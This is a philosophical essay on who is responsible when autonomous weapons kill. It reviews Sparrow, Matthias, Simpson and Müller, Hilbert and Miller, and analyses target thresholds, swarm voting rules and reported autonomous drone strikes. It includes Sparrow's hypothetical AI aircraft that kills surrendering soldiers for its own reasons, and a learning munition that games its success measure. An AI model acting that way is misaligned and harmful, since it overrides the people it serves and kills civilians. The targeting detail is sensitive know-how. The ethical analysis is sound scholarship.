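Most of the argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A war is just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. We can fairly hold people responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it.
3. The designers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon don't control whom it attacks.
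4. The people who order its use and launch it don't control that either.
5. The weapon itself can't be responsible.
6. So nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes, and it is wrong to use it in war.

Sparrow accepts the first premise and draws the conclusion. Matthias, who writes about machines in general, thinks that society can't do without machines that learn, and that morality and the law will therefore have to find a way to deal with the gap.

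Matthias holds that people have control if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. The maker of a device normally passes control to its user through a manual that describes what the device will do. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that from a candle.

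A machine that learns can do something that neither its operator nor its programmers intended. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command to go there. The programmers can say that their method was sound and that the rover relied on what it had recorded on Mars, which was never part of their program.

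He thinks programmers lose control by degrees. They can read every line of a conventional program, but not what a neural network has learned. They can only test how it responds, and they can't see what it has failed to learn. If it keeps learning in use, even the test results go out of date. Since it learns by trial and error, its errors are part of how it works, not faults someone could have removed.

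The river-crossing munition doesn't learn in use, so its test results stay valid. But if its software is a trained network, the point about what a network has failed to learn fits the lorry with the crane rather well. Matthias also anticipates the reply that people know the error rate. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, he says, a particular lift may still go wrong, so the figure doesn't help decide who is responsible. That conclusion seems too hasty, because the commander in the first version can't tell which vehicle a munition will mistake for a radar, but does know how big a risk the launch creates and can decide not to take it.

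### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow imagines a more disturbing case, in which an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI hasn't malfunctioned; it knows they are surrendering and has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

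On this view, programmers who warned buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets are not to blame when it does, because the people who sent it into battle accepted that risk. The more the aircraft learns and chooses for itself, the less its programmers can predict what it will do, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The obvious alternative is to hold the commander responsible. Officers who order artillery fire accept that some shells will land off target, and we hold them responsible for those shells. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because its orders then influence what it does but don't determine it. The officer would be blamed for a decision they didn't make and couldn't control.

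That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. We could dock a robot's wages or scrap it, but this wouldn't be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that might move us to pity. A robot like that would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put someone in harm's way. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do.

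Sparrow gives several reasons for insisting that someone be responsible. If nobody is, we treat our enemies like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. And the rules of war cannot apply unless we can say whose conduct they govern. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that *typically* kill without anyone being responsible.

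He also concedes that the weapons of 2007 were still like artillery. By that standard the river-crossing munition is too, since it has a threshold but no ends or values of its own, so his main argument doesn't apply to it. But his remark about anti-personnel mines does. When armies use them, he says, no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed, and it is mere accident which civilians die. The munition resembles a mine in this respect, because nobody made a decision about the place where the lorry was. Since a mine has no autonomy in his sense, the worry about present-day weapons doesn't depend on machines having minds.

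### Blame, explanation and repair

People who argue about responsibility gaps often mean different things by "responsible". Someone is blameworthy if they did wrong without a good excuse, so that others may resent or punish them. Someone is answerable if they owe others an explanation. Someone can also owe repair, such as compensation or an apology, without having done anything wrong. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents may well owe the neighbour a new pane, even if they were watching the child carefully.

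Matthias combines the first two. He counts a person as responsible either if they should be able to explain themselves or if others may rightly resent or praise them. Sparrow does something similar, since the relatives' claim to be told why someone died is a demand for an explanation, and his question about whom to try for a war crime is about blame.

The distinction matters for the premise that someone must be responsible for the deaths in a just war. The premise is hard to believe if "responsible" means "to blame". A shell with an invisible flaw in its fuse can kill a bystander even if everyone from the factory to the gun crew did their job properly, and nobody thinks that this alone makes artillery unjust. The premise is much more plausible if it means that someone must be able to tell the lorry driver's family why there were munitions over that road, and must compensate them. An army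 can do this in both versions of the case.

### Blaming people for the risk they took

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of autonomous weapons against Sparrow. They agree that responsibility gaps like the one he describes exist in civilian life. When two ten-year-olds in Britain murdered a toddler in 1993, nobody was fully responsible, assuming that the parents couldn't have foreseen it. But they deny that child soldiers create such a gap. Adults who arm children are responsible for what the children do, because they gave weapons to people who weren't competent to use them. Simpson and Müller say the same of anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous weapon. They accept Sparrow's point that commanders may not control whom the weapon attacks, but reject the premise that responsibility for a result requires control over it, since a person who carelessly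 hands over a task is responsible for how it turns out.

Their discussion of simpler machines is more useful for the river crossing. They start with a bridge that engineers have to build to a required level of reliability and officials have to inspect. Drivers have to respect its weight limit. If everyone does this and the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody is at fault. They also discuss a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. The company that sells it is responsible for the side effects and may owe compensation, but it isn't blameworthy if the drug is reliable enough and valuable overall.

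They apply the same reasoning to weapons and conclude that a robot may sometimes kill a civilian without anyone being blameworthy. They accept that this is a gap in blame, but they deny that a just war requires someone to blame for every death.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. It must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than human forces would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They compare such a weapon to a dam that could burst but still leaves the villagers downstream safer than natural floods would.

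In the first version of the case, the munitions make one mistake per thousand vehicles, so with 500 vehicles they make half a mistake on average. If pilots sent to destroy the same radars would hit one civilian vehicle on average, the munitions meet the first condition. The second condition is about technology, but it seems natural to extend it to how people use the weapon. If the commander could have searched a quarter of the area without endangering the troops, and only a quarter of the vehicles would have passed through it, the commander can be blamed for running four times the necessary risk.

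Blaming people for the risk they take means also blaming those who hit no civilian vehicle, which armies may not like. The chance of at least one mistake in this operation is about 39 per cent, so if a hundred commanders took the same risk, about 61 of them would hit no civilian vehicle by mistake. If the risk was unjustified, all hundred were equally wrong to take it, and an army that investigates only the strikes that kill civilians will miss most of them.

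In the second version, nobody knowingly took a risk. If lorries with cranes are rare in the region and the testing was otherwise thorough, it is hard to see whom to blame. But a clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks. A munition that randomly misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand has about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on 3,000 test vehicles. The officials who approve it can know that it may have undiscovered faults, though not which ones.

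A low average error rate can also hide a high risk to particular people. Suppose one vehicle in a thousand has a folded crane, and the munitions are otherwise perfect. Their error rate is then one in a thousand, but anyone who drives a lorry with a folded crane past them is almost certain to be attacked. Simpson and Müller hold that a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it. Once someone discovers the fault, the munitions fail this test, however low their average error rate. Until then, an army can justify to these drivers only the risk it had reason to believe in, which is much smaller than the one they faced.

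On this approach, the two versions come out roughly as follows.

| | Known error rate | Fault that no test revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Who deserves blame | The commander, if the risk was unjustified or easy to reduce; otherwise nobody | Nobody, if the testing was good enough; otherwise whoever skimped on it or approved it |
| Who owes an explanation | The commander, for launching at that risk | The designers, for what they tested, and the commander, for relying on it |
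| Who owes repair | The state that used the munition | The same state, which might recover the money from the manufacturer |

### Accepting responsibility before the launch

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a different solution, which *A Moral Bind?* (2023) restates. They would allow an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for what it does, including what nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit". The person hopes that nothing goes wrong but agrees to take the blame if it does, as a judgment on their character and not just on their official role. On this view, responsibility does not always require control over the result. The proposal also answers Sparrow's complaint that blaming the officer is unfair, because the officer has agreed to take the blame.

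In the first version the gambit adds little, since a commander who knows the error rate is responsible for running the risk whether or not they accept that responsibility. In the second it adds something, because someone has agreed in advance to answer for what happens to the lorry, so the driver's family knows whom to ask.

But agreeing to take the blame probably can't make someone *blameworthy*. A person who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend doesn't, but hasn't defaulted on anything. Likewise, a commander who signed for the munition's errors owes the family an explanation and perhaps an apology, but didn't wrong the driver by failing to foresee the crane. One could reply that the commander did wrong by risking someone else's life at all. That may be right, but then the commander is to blame for taking an unjustified risk, and would be even without signing.

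In an armed force, the person who "accepts" responsibility may be a junior officer who can't easily refuse. Accepting responsibility makes blame fairer only if the person is free to refuse and refusing would stop the launch.

Taddeo and Blanchard themselves think the gambit is permissible only for non-lethal weapons. They classify weapons by what people use them for, so a weapon meant to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even if it might kill someone. That could cover the river-crossing munition, which is aimed at radars, but radar vehicles normally have crews, and a commander who expects the crews to die can hardly call the munition non-lethal. The gambit is then unavailable in the case it would help most.

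### Human intentions inside a learning system

Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that nobody needs to take on responsibility in this way, because the connection between people and the machine already existed. He writes about American liability law and commercial AI, not weapons, but his argument is general.

Every learning system, Hilbert says, starts with an objective function, a formula for what counts as success, and people choose it. They also choose the training data, decide where to deploy the system, and give it instructions. They have a duty to watch for harm afterwards. The system's behavior results from all these choices combined. The chain from human intentions to the output is "never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". Hilbert denies that unpredictability disconnects designers and commanders from what a machine does.

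Each one's responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and on what they knew or should have known. He compares the designers to the maker of a fair die, who chooses the odds but not the roll. If a rare streak of rolls would do damage, a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the user. Similarly, in the first version of the lorry case, the designers disclosed that the munitions would mistake one vehicle in a thousand, so much of the responsibility passes to the commander who launched them anyway.

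In the second version there was no warning about cranes, so more responsibility stays with the designers, provided the harm was foreseeable. Hilbert requires only that the *category* of harm was foreseeable. Even if nobody could have been expected to foresee an attack on a lorry because of its crane, anyone could foresee that the munition might mistake some civilian vehicle for a radar. He can therefore find someone responsible where Simpson and Müller might find nobody to blame. But he doesn't say how broad a category may be, and almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough.

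Intention also probably isn't what makes people responsible here. The designers intended the munitions to attack radars. Davidson's naval officer pressed the button intentionally too, and an unbroken chain leads from that press to the sinking of the Bismarck. This makes the sinking something the officer did, but whether the officer was at fault depends on what they knew and how careful they were. Hilbert seems to agree, because he grades culpability on the law's usual scale of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. But there can be an unbroken chain of intentional choices without anyone in it having been even negligent.

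His proposals work better for explanation and repair. Outsiders can rarely prove what went wrong inside an opaque model, so he suggests that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and require the company to show that it took enough care. He also points to schemes that compensate people without deciding who was at fault. The United States taxes every vaccine dose to pay for a compensation fund, and about 60 per cent of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for autonomous weapons could pay the driver's family long before anyone worked out what the software did.

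### Many people, each partly responsible

Hilbert admits that the law still lacks a good way to decide each person's share of responsibility when many people build one system. Miller (2025) gives a more developed account of shared responsibility, which addresses a weakness in Sparrow's argument. Sparrow considers in turn whether the programmer, the commander or the machine is responsible, but never whether several people might be responsible together.

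In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies the pictures and concludes that he is burying one, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each intentionally does one part, and they share the aim of killing the man if and only if he is laying a bomb. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. Miller calls this collective responsibility, but only the individuals bear it.

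He applies the idea to weapons whose effects are hard to predict. Politicians and commanders are responsible for the resulting harm if they deployed such a weapon when they knew, or should have known, that its effects were hard to predict. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He would match any punishment to each person's contribution, so commanders would normally face harsher punishment than their subordinates.

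The fuel lorry is a harder case than the bomb-layer, because nobody at the river shared the aim of destroying it. Joint responsibility for the lorry must depend on what people knew or should have known. They knew a good deal in the first version, but in the second they knew only in general that such weapons make unforeseen mistakes. That may be enough to make them answer for using one near civilian traffic, but it is a weak basis for punishing anyone.

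In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also replies to Sparrow, arguing that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility. This works for the commander, the staff and the operator, but less obviously for the designers, who may work for a private company outside the chain of command.

When responsibility is spread over so many people, they can divide the compensation they owe, but they can't divide blame in the same way. Ten people who owe compensation equally pay a tenth each. But suppose the designers could have tightened the threshold, the officials could have forbidden the munition near civilian roads, and the commander could have waited until the roads were empty. If each of them ought to have taken that precaution, each is to blame for not taking it, and the others' failures are no excuse.

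The real danger is that nobody knows enough. In a variant of the first version, the error rate never reaches the commander's headquarters. The designers know that the munitions misidentify one vehicle in a thousand, but not how busy the roads are. The staff know that 500 vehicles will pass, but believe that the munitions hardly ever make mistakes. Nobody has both figures, so nobody can work out the risk. The tracing condition is meant to rule out this problem, and adding more people to the list of those responsible would not solve it.

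Miller proposes changing people's jobs, since institutions can create new responsibilities by attaching them to a role. If an army makes one officer obtain both figures before every launch, an officer who fails to do so has clearly neglected a duty. If the army gives nobody this task, the people who organised it that way bear some responsibility. This seems the best reply to the worry about dilution, though it works only if someone sets up the roles before the lorry arrives.

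Miller would prohibit weapons that no human can override once they are active, even if responsibility for their use is shared. This rules out the river-crossing munition whenever the enemy can jam its link.

### Weapons that keep learning

All these replies work only if somebody can find out roughly what the weapon does. This is harder when the weapon keeps learning after deployment. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) contrasts such weapons with static ones, which learn from a fixed set of data and then stop. Testers can certify a static weapon, but if a weapon keeps learning, its certificate describes only what it was like when tested. An enemy can also use camouflage and deception to teach it the wrong things.

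The article mentions two recent cases of drones that reportedly attacked without a human operator. According to a June 2026 report, Ukrainian forces had used ten drones that chose their own targets after losing their communications link. In July, a Russian drone struck Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Neither weapon was adapting to battlefield data, according to the article. No confirmed use of a weapon that does so has turned up, though someone may have one.

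Miller distinguishes learning between missions from learning during one. If the munitions learn only between missions, the army can test the new version before using it, and for the purposes of responsibility it is a new weapon. Munitions that learn during a mission can change after they are launched. Suppose the river-crossing munitions share the result of every strike and measure success by the size of the explosion. The first lorry they hit by mistake is full of fuel and explodes far more violently than any radar. The remaining munitions start targeting lorries over radars. By the second hour, the error rate that the commander saw before the launch no longer applies.

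This looks like the case Matthias had in mind, since no one programmed the munitions to hunt lorries and no one could have predicted when they would start. Yet there are people to blame. Hilbert would start with the designers, who chose a foolish measure of success. His one exception, a machine that replaces its own objectives, doesn't apply because the munitions still have the objective that people gave them. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that its behaviour will change in untested ways can't claim to have met any standard of reliability, so greater unpredictability strengthens the case for blaming whoever launched it.

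Blame is harder to place if everyone has been more careful. The designers might choose a better measure of success, limit how far the munitions may change, and test them thoroughly at those limits. If a munition then changes within the limits and hits the lorry with the crane, the case is much like the second version, and quite possibly nobody is at fault.

But it is harder to investigate than the second version. After the strike on the lorry with the crane, investigators can take another munition from the store, show it a similar lorry, and find out what went wrong. If the munition was learning during its mission, the software that chose the lorry may have existed for only a few minutes before the explosion destroyed it. The commander can still explain why they launched the munition, but unless it transmitted a record of its changes before it exploded, it may be impossible to tell the driver's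 family why it attacked that lorry.

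## Whether a mission goal can be written into a weapon

The munition hit the fuel lorry at the river crossing because of settings people had chosen, whoever answers for the strike. The commander wanted the troops to get across alive. Staff officers, analysts and engineers turned that goal into a type of target, then into sensor readings, then into a rule for attacking. Each step was reasonable enough, but each left out something the commander cared about.

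### From a purpose to a list of settings

The staff choose air-defence radars as the target class, but that class doesn't quite fit the purpose of protecting the troops. It leaves out a gun crew who aim by eye, and it includes a radar whose missiles can't reach the river.

The order was to *silence* the radars, which can be done without destroying them. Aircraft can jam a radar, and crews who fear an attack may switch theirs off. If a radar stays off for two hours, the commander's goal is met. But the munition can only attack, so the order to silence the radars becomes an order to destroy them.

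Designers and intelligence analysts have to describe a radar in terms that a sensor can measure. They could use its radio signal, as the designers of the Harpy did, or its shape. A munition that homes in on signals doesn't attack a radar that is switched off, which suits the commander only while the radar stays off. A munition that recognises shapes attacks the radar whether it is on or off. It may also attack a radar that the commander's own side has captured, because its shape doesn't show who owns it.

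The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, seems to choose targets by shape. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, its software looks for objects that match stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. Matching images is a fair way to put the goal "destroy the enemy's most valuable equipment" into software, but it doesn't detect whether a tank's crew is trying to surrender.

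Even a perfect description of a class of targets can leave out part of what people want. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported their position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't target her, though a weapon programmed to kill might legally have done so. Such a weapon would have classified her correctly, but "lawful target" didn't express everything the soldiers meant.

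The area and the time limit lose the least when the goal is written into the weapon, because they are already numbers. But if the boats arrive ninety minutes late, the munitions spend most of their time protecting nobody and stop half an hour after the crossing begins. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, it can also become uncertain whether a munition is inside the area, because it has to find its position in some other way. The V2U appears to compare its camera picture with stored images of the terrain, according to cUAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI guided Russian drone built with foreign components*.

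Rules for aborting an attack are the hardest to translate. Since the munition can't detect that the commander has cancelled the crossing, the designers have to substitute something it can detect, such as the loss of radio contact. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target through its own image recognition, an operator, and other intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, only image recognition is left. That may not be enough to justify an attack, so the drone may have to withdraw.

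Aborting when the link is lost is a sensible rule, but it lets the enemy make every munition abort by jamming the link. An army that keeps losing drones to jamming therefore has a strong motive to remove this rule first, even though it protects civilians better than any other abort rule. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, notes in an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point that drones in Ukraine are taking over more of the targeting as jamming cuts them off from their operators.

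### Rules that people write and features that software learns

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to write the laws of war into a robot explicitly. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes his "ethical governor", which takes its name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. One part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before the robot can fire. The attack must meet two conditions:

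- It breaks none of the prohibitions, which come mainly from the law of war.
- At least one obligation, such as an order to destroy enemy armour in a certain area, requires it.

The governor then compares the expected harm to civilians with the military importance of the target, and searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the harm acceptable. If it finds none, the robot holds fire. Arkin tested the governor in a simulation of a real event from 2006, when American forces watched a large group of Taliban at a funeral and didn't attack because the group was in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack for the same reason.

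The great advantage of this design is that a lawyer can read the rules before the operation and object to them. But the rules contain words like "cemetery", "radar" and "surrendering", and other software has to determine whether they apply. A map can do this for a cemetery. For a radar, the governor depends on vehicle-recognition software. If that software labels a lorry with a folded crane as a radar, attacking the lorry appears to break no prohibition and to fulfil the order to destroy radars, so the governor approves the attack. Weighing harm has a similar weakness, because someone has to supply a number for the target's importance.

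Engineers now rarely write down what a vehicle looks like. They train a neural network on labelled pictures until it sorts them correctly. They choose the pictures, but training determines which features the network uses, and those may not be the ones anyone had in mind. In a medical example, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. The networks could also identify very accurately which hospital an X-ray came from. Because pneumonia was much more common among one hospital's patients, features that identified the hospital helped predict pneumonia even though they were not signs of the disease.

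Something similar could easily happen with the munition. Suppose that nearly all its training pictures of radars come from one military exercise, where each radar stood beside a generator on a trailer. The network may learn to recognise the generator instead of the radar. At the river it would then attack a lorry on a building site and overlook a radar that runs on mains power. More pictures from the same exercise wouldn't reveal the fault. The designers would need pictures of radars without generators and generators without radars, which is more or less the tracking test in a laboratory.

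An enemy can exploit either design. If it knows that the rules forbid attacks near hospitals, it can (unlawfully) park a radar beside one. If it learns which features the network relies on, it can hide them or put them on something worthless. It can also feed false data to a weapon or its crew. In Devitt's example, an enemy plants a warning that civilians are in front of a building. Civilians happen to be there, so the tank crew who believe the warning are right only by luck, like the tennis viewer.

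Combining a trained recogniser with explicit limits seems better than using either alone. The limits will stop an attack on anything the recogniser labels as an ambulance, but they won't protect an ambulance that it labels as a radar. Software that accepts written instructions might handle more exceptions than Arkin's lists do. Somebody would still have to set the level of certainty required for an attack and check whether the software applies the word "radar" to the same things as the commander does.

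### One intention and four error rates

The matching threshold sets how sure the software must be before it declares a match. In an invented example, an area contains 10 radars and 500 other vehicles. With a loose threshold, the software matches 95 per cent of the radars and 1 per cent of the other vehicles. On average it makes 9.5 correct matches and 5 false ones, so about 34 per cent of its matches are wrong. With a strict threshold, it matches 70 per cent of the radars and 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles. It then averages 7 correct matches and 0.5 false ones, so about 7 per cent are wrong.

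| Threshold | Other vehicles in the area | Radars matched | Other vehicles matched | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 500 | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| Loose | 5,000 | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |
| Strict | 500 | 7 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Strict | 5,000 | 7 | 5 | 42% |

In general, if there are *R* radars and *N* other vehicles, and the software matches a fraction *d* of the radars and a fraction *f* of the others, the share of matches that are wrong is *fN* / (*fN* + *dR*). The commander's intention doesn't appear in the formula, and it is the same in all four rows. The designers chose *d* and *f* when they set the threshold, and *N* depends on the traffic that day.

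This is why a good test result can mislead a commander. If the designers tested the loose threshold on 500 radars and 500 other vehicles, they would expect 475 correct matches and 5 false ones, and could honestly report that 99 per cent of the matches were right. On the busy roads by the river, 84 per cent of the matches would be wrong at the same threshold, because there are 500 other vehicles for every radar.

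Moving the threshold from strict to loose catches 2.5 more radars on average. On the quiet roads, it also wrongly matches 4.5 more vehicles, or 1.8 for each extra radar. On the busy roads, it wrongly matches 45 more, or 18 for each extra radar. A commander might accept 1.8 wrongly matched vehicles per extra radar, since a surviving radar could get an aircrew killed, but be appalled by 18. Designers who fix the threshold in the factory can't know which of these ratios will result.

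A loose threshold on busy roads also defeats the military purpose. If the staff have only twelve munitions and each attacks the first match it finds, about two will hit radars and about ten will hit something else.

The table assumes that the software assesses each vehicle once. A munition that circles for two hours may pass over the same lorry many times. If each pass carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match in ten passes would be almost 10 per cent. Errors like the one caused by the folded crane don't accumulate in this way, because the software gets that lorry wrong on every pass and most other lorries right on every pass. The commander can't tell from a single error rate which kind of error to expect.

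### When several munitions have to agree

Munitions that share readings need a rule for combining them. Suppose three munitions each assess every vehicle using the loose threshold, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for attacking | Radars attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Wrong attacks among 5,000 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one munition reports a match | 99.99% | 2.97% | About 149 |
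| One munition leads and the others follow it | 95% | 1% | 50 |
| At least two report a match | 99.3% | 0.03% | 1 or 2 |
| All three report a match | 85.7% | 0.0001% | Almost none |

The munitions, their cameras and the threshold are the same in every row. An engineer who changes "any" to "at least two" in the software is deciding when the munitions attack. The change prevents nearly 150 wrong attacks, but the munitions miss slightly more radars.

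The figures are too optimistic, however, because three munitions running the same software don't make independent errors. If one of them mistakes the folded crane for a radar, all three probably will, and then every rule leads to an attack on that lorry. Voting guards against a blurred picture or a noisy sensor, but guarding against a fault in the training takes a different kind of evidence, such as a reading from a radio receiver that shows whether the supposed radar is transmitting.

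Oktenli describes three ways to organise a swarm. In a small group where each drone must reach its own threshold before the group attacks, investigators can trace the decision fairly easily, at least if people confirm each step and the system records it. A large operation may count as a success if enough drones get through, and then no single drone's behaviour shows whether the operation was lawful. If one drone leads, it is clear where the decision lies, but anyone who deceives the leader deceives all its followers. The large operation differs slightly from the other two, because the number of drones that must get through doesn't determine when any of them attacks.

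He concludes that the choice of rule is a legal decision as well as a technical one, and that it belongs in the legal review states must carry out before adopting a new weapon. That seems right. The reviewers could ask for a table like the one above, with measured error rates, including how often the munitions make the same mistake at once.

Drones that fly as a group don't necessarily make decisions as a group. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, mentioned by Oktenli, about 100 drones struck at once, reportedly with a pilot for each. The V2U flies in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), and the drones coordinate by visual markings, according to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). Markings can keep a group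 in formation even if no drone uses another's readings to decide whether to attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, believing they were defending themselves. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered the many types available around the world instead of reflecting the threat from Iraq. Commanders had decided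 what to protect and the crew decided to fire, but the crew saw a missile on their screen because of the criteria engineers had written.

On 2 April a battery shot down an American F/A-18 after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the order caused it to fire by itself, which the crew's superiors had not intended.

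In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so many friendly flights, even very rare errors were likely to kill someone. The board also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which its crews had learned to trust, suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

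The evidence for these cases is unusually good because the investigators were from the countries involved and could question the crews and examine the equipment. For the later cases, outsiders have had to rely on wreckage and the parties' statements.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that, during the war in Libya in 2020, drones and loitering munitions had hunted retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, as one of the weapons. It said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

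The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do and said that it had been among the weapons used, but didn't identify anyone it had killed without an operator choosing the target. Newspapers around the world nonetheless reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim could still be true.

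It is therefore impossible to tell whether an operator picked each target on a screen or set an area and let the software search it. Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was there, but not usually which mode it was in.

A drone's model name is weak evidence of whether an operator could control it. The web page for Bondar's report at CSIS, a Washington think tank, says that intercepted V2U drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. According to cUAS Hub, a pilot can fly the V2U over a mobile phone network, through a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. Both accounts could be true if they describe different batches, in which case only some V2Us would have been beyond an operator's control.

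### A Ukrainian claim about an earlier test

A June 2026 report describes a test two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones chose their own targets. If the report is true, the test predates any known Russian case. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises a New Scientist article, attributes the account to a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who said the drones killed two Russian soldiers. The drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Homeland Security Newswire names the source as the developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy.

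This claim comes from a drone maker describing his own drones, and a single test in 2024 doesn't show that the technology worked reliably or that anyone used it again. The test is compatible with the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, which held in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed people for tasks such as identifying a target.

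If the story is accurate, the goal was very easy to write into the weapon. "Destroy everything" needs no radar profile and hardly any threshold, and it keeps almost all its meaning when written into the weapon. It would also have made a medic or a farmer a target. So being easy to write into a weapon is no evidence that a goal is a good one, and may be a sign that people have left out the exceptions.

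### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall nearby and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published an investigation in late August. As Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises it, Ukrainian officers and specialists concluded that no one was steering the drone, a type called Molniya, when it attacked. Their evidence was as follows:

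- Molniya drones from these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- The drones contained small Nvidia computers, which can run image-recognition software.
- Specialists read an unencrypted computer and found images of the terrain, as well as code showing which kinds of object the software was to recognise and attack.

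Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route, so the missing antennas don't prove that software selected anything. The code is much better evidence that it did, although the specialists who read it work for one side in the war.

In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was in the recovered Molniya. The New York Times has since photographed the computers in two wrecks, and Nvidia has confirmed that they are its products. But both computers came from other drones, and the wreck of the one that killed three people doesn't appear in the Times article, according to Meduza. It is reasonable to infer that drones of one type in one series of attacks worked alike, but this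 is unproven, and Outlook India notes that Russia hasn't publicly confirmed any of it.

The claim that such drones were in use predates the deaths, so nobody invented it to explain them. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas there in large numbers. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya", utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* attributes a similar claim to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, who described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer.

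Accounts differ on what people told the drone to do. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that operators sent it to a specific petrol station, where its software looked for propane tanks. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* and Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* say only that operators sent it towards the area. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a summary labelled "AI generated", says that the drone "independently selected" the petrol station.

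| Account | Who chose this petrol station | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| The Insider, Meduza, Outlook India | People | The propane tanks, or whichever part of the station to hit |
| Help Net Security, Glavcom | Possibly the software | The object to attack within an area |
| OECD | The software | The petrol station |

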